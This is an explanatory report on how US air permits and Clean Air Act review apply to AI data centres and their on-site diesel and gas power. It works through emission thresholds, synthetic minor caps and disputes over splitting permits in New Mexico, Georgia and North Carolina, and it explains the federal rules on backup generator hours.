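# Air permits and public review for AI data centres in the United States

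## What at a data centre pollutes the air, and who regulates it?

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of national consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). It also cites a Department of Energy projection that they will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, with AI as the likely main cause of the growth.

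Some of the equipment that powers data centres burns diesel or natural gas, and US law requires developers to get an air permit before installing most such equipment. State agencies issue most air permits, a few counties and cities issue their own, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the rules they work under. Developers' lawyers now treat the permit as a serious obstacle, and Nasi and Wussow (2026) call air permitting "a critical bottleneck" in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. The permit file also matters to neighbours because it is often the best public record of what a developer plans to install.

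### The machines and what they emit

Almost all the air pollution a data centre adds locally comes from fuel burned on site. The servers emit nothing themselves; they turn electricity into heat, which a cooling system carries away. When the electricity comes from the grid, power plants elsewhere emit the pollution from generating it, under their own permits.

Most large sites burn some diesel. When the grid fails, batteries supply power for the first moments, then diesel generators take over until the grid returns. Operators also run the generators occasionally to test them. The engines are off for most of the year, but a big site may have dozens, and an air agency has to consider what they could emit as well as what they usually emit.

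Natural gas is the newer fuel, and it supplies a site's main power, day and night. Some developers burn it in turbines, which work like jet engines bolted to a generator, and others in reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a lorry's. The sizes vary widely. Elon Musk's xAI had 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines running at its Colossus sites around Memphis, Tennessee, by the middle of 2026. Meta plans 813 small gas generators of 450 kilowatts each for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. Both figures come from *Bypassing the Grid*, a study of permits, company filings and satellite images by Thomas, the head of Cleanview, which tracks power projects. Sites with gas plants still have diesel backup, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group that counted 74 gas plants planned for direct connection to data centres.

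A utility that wants steady power usually buys a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to make more electricity. Such plants have long waiting lists, so data-centre developers often take smaller turbines and engines that they can get sooner. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, a report from the research group Global Energy Monitor, found that engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the gas technology proposed for data centres, against 17% for other gas projects around the world. Engines and simple turbines are less efficient than combined-cycle plants and emit more per unit of electricity.

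Four pollutants come up again and again in the permits:

- **Nitrogen oxides (NOx)** are gases from burning fuel that irritate the airways, aggravate asthma and react in the air to form ozone and fine particles.
- **PM2.5** means particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair, which get deep into the lungs and in some cases into the blood.
- **Carbon monoxide** comes from fuel that has not burned completely, and it reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen.
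- **Formaldehyde**, a carcinogen, also forms when gas burns incompletely, and the law puts it in a separate class of "hazardous" air pollutants.

NOx gets the most attention below, partly because it is harmful in itself and also contributes to particle pollution. The EPA's *Particulate Matter (PM) Basics* explains that most particles in the air form there from gases such as nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. An engine with a clean-looking exhaust can therefore still add to PM2.5 some distance away. Gas plants also emit carbon dioxide, which affects the climate but not the health of people living nearby.

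### Why AI sites build their own power

Until recently, data centres bought their electricity from the grid. The alternative is to use a power plant on the customer's side of the utility's meter, which the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power.

Developers are making the switch because grid connections take too long. In the part of northern Virginia known as Data Center Alley, a new connection can take up to seven years, Thomas reports. The utility AEP Ohio refused all new data-centre agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied the load. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting to connect grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 gigawatts in November 2025. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site that opens two years late loses $6–7 billion in revenue, and the extra fuel for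 an inefficient turbine costs little by comparison.

xAI showed how fast the alternative could be. In 2024 it had its first Memphis computers running after about four months, on gas generators that arrived on trailers. It ran some turbines there without permits, and the legal fight over them was still going on in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

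Developers can build behind-the-meter power plants without the approval of utilities or of the regional operators responsible for the grid's reliability, Fortune (2026) reported. This makes the air permit more important than it used to be. For a plant that never connects to the grid, the air agency may be the main outside body that looks closely at the equipment.

It is hard to say how much of this will ever be built. Thomas counted 59 sites with about 90 gigawatts planned in mid-2026. MIT Technology Review's figure for October was over 115 gigawatts. Martos counted 189 gigawatts, apparently in part because that count includes plants that are dedicated to data centres but not behind the meter. Thomas found only about 2 gigawatts actually running, three quarters of it xAI's. That total agrees with the worldwide figure in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power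 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Estimates of what is under construction range from about 1 gigawatt (Thomas) to 16.9 (Martos), and they probably differ on what counts as having started.

I think the big numbers, such as Thomas's 90 gigawatts, are a better guide to air agencies' workload than to future pollution. About 32 of those gigawatts already had permits, so agencies have ruled on many plants that nobody has begun to build.

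### Who does what under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act, the federal law on air pollution, splits the job of regulating it between the federal government and the states.

The EPA sets national air quality standards, which limit the concentrations of six common pollutants in outdoor air: ozone, particles, nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and lead. The standards apply to the air over a whole area rather than to individual chimneys. Where the air breaks a standard, the EPA declares a nonattainment area for that pollutant, and stricter permit rules apply.

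The EPA also limits what each type of equipment may emit wherever it stands, so a new turbine faces the same federal limits at a data centre as at a paper mill. The EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page that collects the rules for developers, lists separate standards for turbines, stationary engines and portable engines. The revised turbine standard of January 2026 has a subcategory for "temporary" turbines in use for less than 24 months. The law firm Clark Hill notes that the use of this subcategory at data centres has drawn criticism where no replacement power source is in sight.

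Each state must write a plan for meeting the national standards, called a State Implementation Plan (SIP), and submit it to the EPA, which approves or rejects it. The plan must include a programme for reviewing new pollution sources before they are built. A state may be stricter than the federal minimum but not laxer. If a state has no approved programme, the EPA generally writes a federal one and either issues the permits itself or delegates that job to the state. The EPA also issues permits for most sources on tribal land. Elsewhere, state and local air agencies issue the vast majority of permits.

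A few counties and cities run their own air agencies, which apply the Clean Air Act and must judge applications by the rules in the approved plan, much as a state agency would. Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix, has one. When the chip maker TSMC wanted to begin building part of a factory there before receiving its air permit, the EPA addressed its answer to the director of the county's Air Quality Department, according to the notes to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025).

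A city council or county board regulates land use rather than air. It decides whether a data centre, or a power plant beside it, may be built on a particular site. Its powers come from state law, and depending on the state it can consider things that an air agency can't, such as noise, traffic or appearance. Counties may also decide on financial support for a project, which is separate from air regulation. Doña Ana County in New Mexico approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement for Project Jupiter, a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle.

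### New Source Review and the operating permit

The review before construction is called New Source Review. Every state plan must allow the air agency to determine whether a new or enlarged source would interfere with meeting the national standards, and to stop the project if it would. The programme has three branches.

**Prevention of Significant Deterioration** covers major sources in places where the air meets the standard, or where there is too little data to tell. A source is major if its potential to emit, the most it could emit in a year given its design and enforceable limits, reaches a legal threshold. The program is meant to keep clean air from worsening towards the limits set by the standards. The applicant must use the best available control technology and show, normally with a computer model of how the exhaust spreads, that the plant will not cause or contribute to a breach of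 the standards.

**Nonattainment New Source Review** covers major sources in places where air pollution already exceeds a standard. It is tougher, requiring the applicant to meet the lowest emission rate achievable for that kind of source and to obtain offsets, which are cuts in emissions from other sources nearby to make up for the new ones.

**Minor New Source Review** covers smaller sources and gives states far more freedom. The Act requires states to regulate minor construction "as necessary" to meet the national standards, but it leaves most of the rest to them and does not require individual permits. Many states therefore use a general permit, a standard approval that an agency writes once for a whole category of similar sources, or a permit by rule, which grants the same kind of approval through the state's regulations. A developer typically shows the agency that its project fits the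 category and gets a quicker answer. The program also covers synthetic minor sources, which would be major if their owners had not accepted enforceable limits, such as a cap on running hours, that keep them under the threshold.

An agency applies these tests to each pollutant separately. A gas plant in a county that violates only the ozone standard may need nonattainment review for its NOx, Prevention of Significant Deterioration review for its carbon monoxide and minor review for another pollutant.

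Developers therefore have an incentive to build just outside a nonattainment area, where permit rules are less strict, even though the pollution can still drift in. The Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026), a map by a campaign group, shows four gas projects outside the Dallas–Fort Worth ozone nonattainment area but within a few miles of it. The group says developers often site projects this way. Closeness alone can't prove the motive, as land is also cheaper away from a city.

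S&P Global reported in August 2026 that data centres and their power suppliers often rely on minor permits for backup diesel generators or power sources. This is why a July 2026 EPA proposal to let states decide whether the public gets any say over minor sources has drawn so much attention from industry and health groups.

Besides the construction permits required under New Source Review, major sources need an operating permit under Title V of the Act, which gathers the air rules that apply to the site into one enforceable document. According to the EPA's *Basic Information about Operating Permits*, the state or local agency usually issues the permit, but the EPA's regional offices review and comment on drafts, and members of the public can petition the EPA to object. A few smaller sources also need a Title V permit, but a site that stays minor usually avoids both the stricter construction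 review and the federal oversight that comes with a Title V permit.

### One site, several approvals

No single body approves an AI data centre. A site with its own gas plant may have to deal with most of the following.

| Body | What it decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| City council, county board or planning commission | Whether the land may hold a data centre or a power plant | Usually early |
| State siting board, in some states | Whether a large power plant may go on the site | Before construction |
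| Utility and grid operator | Connection to the grid | Only if the site wants one, now or later |
| State or county air agency | New Source Review | Before work starts on the equipment that will emit |
| The same air agency, with EPA oversight | Title V operating permit | For major sources, generally on an application within a year of starting up |

Federal law sets the order only for the two air permits. Even for those, people disagree about when construction begins, and an EPA proposal of May 2026 to redefine the term was still pending on 1 October. The order of the other approvals depends on state law and on how much risk a developer will take in pursuing several at once.

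State siting review varies most. Thomas describes a 2025 Ohio law that created a 45-day approval for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice, hearing or duty to consult local officials. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month siting review by choosing existing industrial parks. A power plant and the data centre it serves can also be in different states. One of xAI's turbine plants is in Southaven, Mississippi, and powers a data centre just over the state line in Memphis, so Mississippi's air agency regulates the exhaust.

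The company that owns a data centre's servers often does not own the power plant. Under the federal test that Nasi and Wussow describe, an agency treats the data centre and the power plant as one source only if they fall in the same industrial category, are under common control and sit on adjoining or adjacent land. Otherwise, each has its own, smaller emissions total to compare with the threshold for major review.

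A New Source Review permit covers what the owner may build, how much the facility may emit and often how the owner must run the equipment. The air agency that issues it has no grounds under the Clean Air Act to ask what AI models the servers will train, how safe they are or who will use them. It would ask a hospital with the same engines the same questions about emissions. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said in June 2026 that the EPA would not pursue nationwide environmental requirements or recommendations aimed at AI, and that the right practices for each facility were for states and local communities to decide, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*.

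Air permits can delay a lot of AI capacity. Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI capacity in nine instalments from a site in Vineland, New Jersey. Seven of the instalments depend on a 400-megawatt gas plant at the site, and in mid-2026 Nebius was struggling to get the plant's air permit.

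## Does a data centre need a major or a minor air permit?

Most data centres get a minor permit. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) lists their air permits in *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026). On 8 September 2026 the list had about 195 entries. Nearly all were minor New Source Review permits, two were Title V operating permits, and none were major construction permits.

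Many data centres have enough diesel engines to exceed the threshold for a major permit many times over if the engines ran all year. Whether a site is major therefore depends a good deal on how many hours the agency assumes an engine will run, what limits the owner has accepted, and which machines the agency treats as part of the same site.

### The thresholds and what follows from crossing them

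The Clean Air Act sets its thresholds in tons of a pollutant a year, and they fall as the local air gets worse.

| Where the site is | Major at a potential to emit of | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Area that meets the standard | 250 tons of a pollutant, or 100 for certain listed kinds of plant | Prevention of Significant Deterioration |
| Ozone nonattainment area | 100 tons of NOx, falling to 50, 25 or 10 where ozone is worse | Nonattainment New Source Review |
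| PM2.5 nonattainment area | 100 tons, or 70 in areas classed as serious | Nonattainment New Source Review |
| Anywhere | 100 tons of a common pollutant, less where ozone is worse | Title V operating permit |
| Anywhere | 10 tons of one hazardous pollutant, or 25 tons of all of them together | Title V permit and stricter federal equipment standards |

The list of plants with a 100-ton threshold includes oil refineries, cement works and large steam power stations. Data centres are not on it, and neither are plants built from simple turbines or piston engines, because these make no steam. Their threshold is usually 250 tons where the air is clean. A large combined-cycle plant is more efficient, but it makes steam and so faces the stricter 100-ton threshold.

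In areas with clean air, major review requires the best available controls and air modelling, and the agency has up to a year after the application is complete to decide. EPA guidance recommends that the applicant first model the new source alone and then, if necessary, add neighbouring sources and the pollution already in the air.

In a nonattainment area, the offsets have to be larger than the new source's increase in emissions, as the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) noted in comments on a Georgia power plant. The center is a legal group that represents many objectors to data-centre permits. Offsets cost money, and in some areas few are for sale.

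A different threshold applies when an owner enlarges a site that is already major. Under EPA rules, the change is minor if it adds less than a "significant" amount of pollution, which for NOx is 40 tons a year.

Minor sources still face some requirements. Virginia requires best available controls on minor sources too, and New Mexico's regulators reviewed air modelling for a data-centre power plant they classed as minor for construction. The requirements a developer avoids by staying minor therefore vary by state.

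### Potential to emit and the 500-hour default

An agency compares the threshold with a site's potential to emit, which is usually far more than the site actually emits. A gas turbine that supplies a data centre's main power could run all 8,760 hours of the year, so the agency assumes it will unless the permit limits its operation.

In September 1995 guidance, the EPA recommended against using 8,760 hours for emergency generators. It told agencies to estimate the most hours a generator could run, counting hours when grid power might be unavailable and hours needed for maintenance. It suggested 500 hours as a default for worst-case conditions. Owners and agencies may justify a different number, for example with records of local power cuts.

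The default has not changed since 1995. The EPA's web page for data-centre developers, last updated on 1 October 2026, still gives that year's figure and lists no revision.

The 500-hour default, equal to about three weeks of non-stop running, is an assumption for calculating emissions. It does not entitle anyone to run an engine for that long, and separate rules limit the hours that emergency engines may run outside emergencies. Some sites also use diesel engines for everyday power while they wait for a grid connection. The default doesn't cover these because they are not emergency engines, so the agency has to count every hour that the permit allows.

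### Forty diesel generators, worked through

A site with forty diesel generators of 2,750 kilowatts each has 110,000 kilowatts in all. Federal rules limit a Tier 2 engine of this size to 6.4 grams of NOx and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, the forty engines running at full power emit 110,000 × 6.4 = 704,000 grams an hour, which is 0.78 tons an hour, or 388 tons over 500 hours.

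The limit for a Tier 4 generator of this size is 0.67 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, about a tenth as much, and the same calculation gives 41 tons.

State agencies may use their own emission rates. Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) give 18.0 pounds of NOx per megawatt for Tier 2 engines and 1.8 pounds for Tier 4. These appear to be hourly rates, in which case the totals are about a quarter higher.

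| Forty generators of 2,750 kW | Tier 2, federal limit | Tier 2, Virginia's rate | Tier 4, federal limit | Tier 4, Virginia's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of NOx an hour at full power | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Tons in 500 hours | 388 | 495 | 41 | 50 |
| Hours to reach 100 tons | 129 | 101 | 1,231 | 1,010 |

Virginia DEQ puts the threshold for major review at 100 tons a year in most of Northern Virginia, which has long been an ozone nonattainment area. With Tier 2 engines, the site would emit four to five times that much, and it would be major in a clean-air area too. With Tier 4 engines, it would be minor in both places at the default 500 hours. The owner could keep the Tier 2 site below 100 tons by accepting a cap of somewhere between 100 and 130 running hours a year for each generator.

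These sums are simplified, and assume that every engine runs at full power for every hour. The federal limits apply to power at the engine's shaft, which is about a tenth more than the electricity the generator delivers. Manufacturers also meet the limits as an average over several loads, so an engine at full power can emit more than the limit. These two differences probably explain much of the gap between the federal figures and Virginia's. The Tier 2 limit covers NOx and hydrocarbons together, so using it for NOx alone slightly overstates emissions. Tier 4 engines usually depend on a catalyst that has to warm up, and Virginia DEQ warns that short test runs do not always get the full benefit.

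Vantage's VA2 data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, is very similar to this site. It has forty Tier 2 generators of the same size, according to Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026). It also has two diesel engines for restarting the plant after a blackout, and eight gas turbines that supply its main power. In September 2023 the state gave it a minor permit that caps NOx from the whole site at 95 tons a year.

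If the eight turbines ran all year at their permitted rate of 1.41 pounds of NOx an hour each, they would use up about 49 tons of the cap. The remainder would allow the diesel generators to run at full power for fewer than 60 hours.

VA2 emitted 44.7 tons of NOx in 2025, well below its limit. Its diesel engines produced 17.7 tons of that, roughly what they would emit in 20 hours at full power. Virginia DEQ considers such a gap between actual emissions and the limit typical of data centres, because they build so much spare capacity.

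A developer would now struggle to get the same permit. For applications received from 1 July 2026, Virginia DEQ presumes that diesel generators at data centres will have controls equivalent to Tier 4.

### Synthetic minor limits

VA2 is a synthetic minor source because its owner accepted a cap. Without the cap, its diesel generators alone would emit more than 100 tons at the default 500 hours of operation.

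Inspectors can't easily check a yearly total in tons because operators do not usually measure the exhaust of dozens of backup engines continuously. Agencies therefore often limit something operators can meter, such as fuel. Georgia's Environmental Protection Division, for example, limited a Fulton County data centre with 26 diesel generators to 927,643 gallons of diesel a year to hold its NOx emissions to 99 tons. That is enough fuel to run every generator at full load for about 170 hours.

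Georgia EPD's permit for Data Center Fulton, which also has 26 generators, sets limits "such that the facility will not be considered a major source" under Title V. Some owners ask for lower limits for other reasons. According to Georgia EPD, Northern Data requested a limit of 24 tons of NOx on 37 generators in Maysville to keep benzene, a carcinogen, below a state cut-off. At gas plants, hazardous pollutants can matter as much as NOx. In one permit that kept a power plant a minor source, the EPA capped formaldehyde at 8.35 tons, below the major-source threshold of 10.

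Developers seek minor permits mainly for speed. These permits come faster and avoid reviews that can be extensive and costly, according to Rives (2026) in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*. In a nonattainment area, the developer also avoids buying offsets. If the cap is below 100 tons, the site usually avoids Title V as well.

A site can be minor for construction review but major for Title V. In an area with clean air, for example, an owner who accepts a cap of 240 tons a year avoids major construction review but still needs a Title V permit.

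Regulators sometimes encourage developers to keep their projects minor. Data centres tend to grow in phases, and Virginia DEQ advises developers to stay below the major thresholds at every stage. It notes that no fixed time limit applies when it adds phases together to decide whether a project is major.

Neighbours can also benefit from a synthetic minor permit, because it caps the tons a source may emit, while a major source with the best available controls may lawfully emit several hundred. But the value of the cap depends on how well compliance can be checked. SCDES (2026), the South Carolina regulator, has proposed a synthetic minor permit for a data centre in Spartanburg. The Southern Environmental Law Center called the draft limits "not practically enforceable", according to Construction Owners' *Investors Address Pollution Concerns Over $2.8B Spartanburg Data Center*.

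In a long blackout, the Tier 2 site in the example would use up its yearly allowance of 129 hours in less than five and a half days. Its operator would then have to break the permit limit or shut down the servers.

### When does one site count as two?

A 99-ton cap protects neighbours less if one project can get two permits, each with its own cap. The federal single-source test is meant to prevent this by treating facilities as one source if they are in the same industrial category, on adjoining or adjacent land, and under common control. If any one of these conditions is not met, the developer can seek separate permits.

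Adjacency depends on distance. Virginia DEQ generally treats data centres under the same owner as one source if their boundaries are less than an eighth of a mile apart, and as separate sources if they are a quarter of a mile or more apart. For distances in between, it asks whether they fit the "common sense notion of a plant", a phrase from an old court decision. Distance is rarely in dispute when a power plant stands next to the data centre it supplies.

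Control is much more contentious. In an April 2018 letter about a company called Meadowbrook, which the EPA still lists among its guidance for data centres, the agency interpreted control as the power to dictate decisions that affect whether and how another site complies with air rules. Under this interpretation, a power plant can depend on a single customer for all its income without being under that customer's control. Companies that want separate permits rely heavily on this point.

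#### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

The first plan for Project Jupiter, the OpenAI and Oracle data centre in Doña Ana County, had two gas plants, the east and west microgrids, with 41 simple turbines between them. A company called Acoma applied for a separate permit for each plant. The Albuquerque Journal reported projected NOx emissions of 248.9 tons a year for one and 249.97 tons for the other, which is 60 pounds below the 250-ton threshold.

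Opponents told the state that the two plants had the same owner, stood less than a mile apart and served the same customer. Together, they would have emitted nearly 500 tons. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, said dividing the project this way skirted the state's rules.

The objection looks strong, because Acoma could not say that somebody else controlled the second plant. It might have argued that the plants were far enough apart to be treated separately. "Less than a mile" can still be more than a quarter of a mile, which would generally be enough for separate treatment in Virginia, though Virginia's rule of thumb is not binding in New Mexico.

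The developers have since replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas by a chemical reaction, and put them all in one application. New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), a draft analysis dated 29 July, puts the potential to emit below 250 tons for each pollutant. The plant would be minor for construction review but major for Title V. Oracle (2026) urged the state to approve the new application, arguing that it cuts regulated emissions compared with the earlier design. NOx emissions would fall by about half or more.

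The plant would stand just outside the Sunland Park ozone nonattainment area, so the 250-ton threshold applies. The New Mexico Environment Department calculated that the plant would add 0.18 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre of air, well below the 1.96 that the department treats as significant.

The department has not finally decided whether the data centre and the power plant are one source. For now the data centre has no polluting equipment of its own, and the developers expect the fuel cells to supply its backup power as well. If the data centre later needed an air permit for diesel generators, the department would have to apply the test, and the combined emissions might make the whole site a major source.

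In August 2026 the state Supreme Court paused the permit hearing after an environmental group argued that it was premature because the project's gas pipeline still lacked approvals. KANW (2026), a public radio station, reported on 1 September that the department had until 23 November to make its final decision.

#### Covington, Georgia

In Covington, two companies own the equipment, and each applied for its own permit. Serverfarm's data centre has 37 diesel backup generators. VoltaGrid, a Houston company, wants to run 33 gas engines next door to supply the main power until the data centre can get enough electricity from the grid.

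VoltaGrid told the state that neither company would control the other's daily operations, including compliance with the air permits. That statement closely follows the EPA's definition of control. Georgia's regulators accepted in a draft permit that the companies were separate and classed VoltaGrid as a minor source, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petition for Expedited Declaratory Judgment and Enforcement Against VoltaGrid* (2026).

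Local groups want a single major permit for all 70 machines because they serve a single facility. The two companies are closely linked. Serverfarm will buy VoltaGrid's electricity as its primary power source, and Serverfarm, rather than VoltaGrid, has a contract with the city for natural gas. Under the EPA's 2018 reading, though, the groups would need to show that Serverfarm can tell VoltaGrid how to run its engines.

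The groups have also used the companies' claim that they are separate against them. Georgia gives electricity suppliers exclusive territories. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that if VoltaGrid is an independent company selling power to Serverfarm, it is an unlawful retail supplier. VoltaGrid denies that it is a retail supplier under the state's utility laws. The Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, set a hearing for 9 December 2026. South Carolina's utility regulators rejected a similar appeal on 27 August.

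The hearing could also affect the air permit. Georgia law lets a company generate power for its own use without the commission's oversight, so Serverfarm could avoid the problem by owning the gas engines. But that would put both sets of machines under common control, which would make the case for one permit much stronger. The objectors' position is awkward too, since they tell one agency that the companies are separate and another that their equipment is a single source, though both arguments could be right because the two laws use different tests.

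The state has given Serverfarm its permit, according to Inside Climate News' *Georgia’s First ‘Pop-Up’ Power Plant for Data Centers Faces Scrutiny*. VoltaGrid was still waiting for its permit on 31 August 2026, though it had already begun installing engines, Rives reported. VoltaGrid also faces a threatened lawsuit in Texas, where environmental groups say it and another firm wrongly obtained minor permits for gas plants at data centres near San Antonio.

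#### Richmond County, North Carolina

In North Carolina the dispute is about a $10 billion Amazon campus near Hamlet. NCDEQ (2026), the state's Department of Environmental Quality, issued two permits for it on 28 August 2026. One allows Amazon to run 588 emergency backup engines. The other allows Duke Energy to power the site with 57 diesel engines until its grid connection is ready, and Duke must retire them within a year of starting them. NCLCV (2026), the state's League of Conservation Voters, put the combined capacity in the applications at 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as two gas power stations.

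Duke's engines will stand on Amazon's land, but the state counted them as part of Duke's gas plant across the road because Duke will operate them. Rives and Bennett (2026) reported the objections in August. The Southern Environmental Law Center and nearly 40 other groups argued that the companies had brought in Duke to split the emissions artificially, and that the combined total would exceed the threshold for major review. Michelle Carter of the League of Conservation Voters told the public hearing that Amazon would pay for the Duke engines and decide when to turn them on and off. The law center wanted the state to obtain the companies' contract, which it believes would prove that Amazon controls the engines.

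Duke replied that Amazon has no control over anything that could affect Duke's compliance with its air permit. NCDEQ agreed that the two sets of engines are under different control, and added that they serve different purposes at different times and will not normally run together. It also argued that a combined permit could lead to higher emissions overall, which is plausible because a major permit would not have to keep the site below the major threshold. However, the two separate caps can add up to more than a single minor source would be allowed to emit.

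In response to public comments, the department added a condition that Duke's engines may supply only Amazon. This confirms the objectors' point that the engines exist for Amazon's benefit, but the EPA does not treat dependence as control. The contract is better evidence of control. If it lets Amazon decide when the engines run, the objectors have a good argument, but the department's published reasons do not address the contract's terms.

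The split probably makes less practical difference here than it would have in New Mexico. Both companies agreed to fit catalytic controls so that their projects would qualify as synthetic minor sources. Amazon says the controls will cut NOx from its engines by at least 90%, and a major permit might well have required similar equipment. The state also modelled toxic pollutants and checked worst-case operation for both projects. By contrast, Project Jupiter's original plan in New Mexico would have kept nearly 500 tons of NOx a year out of major review.

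The North Carolina dispute may still go to court. In July the Southern Environmental Law Center sued in South Carolina over a similar split at a $3 billion data centre.

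## How long may backup generators run, and how clean must they be?

A permit cap limits pollution from a whole site, while other rules set how clean each backup engine must be based on how much it runs. Federal rules let an owner install Tier 2 diesel generators instead of the much cleaner Tier 4 if they run only in emergencies and for a few other hours a year. An engine that runs more than that outside emergencies loses its emergency status and must meet the standards for engines in everyday use.

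How long backup generators may run depends largely on what counts as an emergency. Since 2025, federal and Virginia officials have allowed data centres to run them in more situations. Virginia has also begun to require cleaner generators at new sites.

### The federal limits on hours

Backup generators may run without limit in an emergency, such as a power cut. Outside emergencies, each engine may run for up to 100 hours a year, according to *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Owners need some of these hours for testing, and Virginia DEQ suggests a schedule of 33 hours a year: 15 minutes a week, an hour each quarter, and two eight-hour tests, one of them due only every third year. At most data centres, testing produces the vast majority of the generators' actual emissions.

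Up to 50 of the 100 hours may go on other non-emergency running, but ordinarily not for money. An owner can't use them to sell power, or to avoid buying electricity when it is most expensive. Kirkland & Ellis' *New EPA Guidance Clarifies When Data Centers and Other Operators May Utilize* sets out the exception, which has five conditions:

- The local balancing authority, the body that matches supply and demand on the grid, or the local operator of the wires must call on the engine.
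- The purpose must be to relieve a limit on the local wires that could otherwise cut off power to an area.
- The call must follow recognised reliability standards, for example those of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).
- The power must stay on the site or support the local grid.
- Somebody must record who called on the engine and under which standard.

The EPA wrote these conditions in 2013 without defining "local balancing authority". For a decade, companies could not be sure who was allowed to ask them to run their engines, or how serious the grid problem had to be.

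### The clarification of May 2025

In January 2025, the utility Duke Energy asked the EPA whether its new programme met the conditions. The programme pays customers to run their emergency generators for up to 50 hours a year when Duke is short of power. The EPA replied in February that it did, and on 1 May published the answer as general guidance. EPA (2025) presented the guidance as a way to help data centres and power companies keep the US ahead in AI.

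The EPA accepted Duke as a local balancing authority largely because Duke described itself as one. The harder issue was when emergency engines could be called on. Grid operators declare energy emergencies at three levels. At Level 1 they have committed, or expect to commit, all the power they have. At Level 3 they are cutting customers off or about to. In 2013 the EPA expressly rejected Level 1 as a reason to call on emergency engines, but it now accepts Level 1 if Level 2 is imminent.

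This loosens the rule, because a general shortage of power is not obviously a limit on local power lines. The EPA argued that the programme would prevent rolling blackouts, which cause local disturbances and could set off every backup generator in the affected area. That argument makes sense only if the blackouts would otherwise have happened.

The forty-generator site described earlier would emit up to 39 tons of NOx in 50 hours at the Tier 2 limit, and about 4 tons at the Tier 4 limit. Only the 50 hours are new, and the five conditions still apply. Sidley notes that the guidance is not binding. The EPA said in 2025 that it was considering "more substantive changes", but its web page for data centres, updated on 1 October 2026, lists no proposal to change the hours.

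### Emergency orders under the Federal Power Act

In a declared grid emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order electricity generation to meet a sudden shortage. In January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, Secretary Chris Wright applied it to backup generators at data centres and other large customers.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* covered PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. From 26 to 31 January, PJM could direct owners to run their backup generators as a last resort before declaring a Level 3 emergency, or during one, and those owners had to comply. The order exempted generators at hospitals, emergency call centres, water works, defence sites and similar places.

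The department argued that tens of gigawatts of backup generation stood idle while the grid risked blackouts. It cited Winter Storm Uri, which killed more than 200 people in 2021. When a data centre switches to its own generators, it frees grid power for other customers.

The EPA treats running under these orders as emergency use, so the engine rules don't limit the hours, and the hours don't count towards the 50-hour limit. The Federal Power Act also protects a company from penalties under environmental law for doing what an order requires, even if that means exceeding its permit's limits on fuel or tons of emissions. Owners must still monitor their engines and keep records as far as the emergency allows. The January order added that they still had to pay any fees or buy any offsets for the extra emissions.

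The Department of Energy's order of 3 July, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), does not include that sentence. It extended an order from late June because of a heatwave. An earlier order came in May, and the American Public Power Association (2026) reported one for 1 to 8 September. *Federal government declares power grid emergency across 13 states and D.C* (Mark, 2026), a post on a markets blog, reports another from 13 to 16 October.

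PJM seems to have used this authority rarely, if at all. It came close to doing so on the evening of 2 July, according to the Department of Energy. Florida used backup generation under three orders during a cold spell in February, the American Public Power Association reported. In Virginia it would be hard to find out whether data centres had run their generators. A DEQ spokeswoman said in January that they need not tell the agency when they do, even in a declared emergency, according to a news story reposted as e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

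The two federal changes let the same engines run both early and late in a shortage. A utility with a programme like Duke's can pay for up to 50 hours as Level 2 approaches, and an emergency order can require the engines to run with no limit on hours as Level 3 approaches. It is less clear that PJM could use the first route, because the Duke letter does not settle whether a balancing authority that covers 13 states is "local".

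Most of the 2026 orders for PJM came in hot weather, when ozone is worst. A last-resort order that lasts a few evenings may add little to a year's NOx emissions, but those emissions can fall on the days with the most ozone.

### Virginia and the planned outage

Virginia defines an emergency more narrowly than the EPA. The federal definition depends mainly on whether normal power is unavailable. Virginia's regulation requires "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable events" beyond the owner's control, such as a grid failure (National Law Review, *What Data Center Developers Need to Know*, 2025). The state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) used to hold that an outage scheduled by the utility did not count as an emergency, because the data centre knew it was coming.

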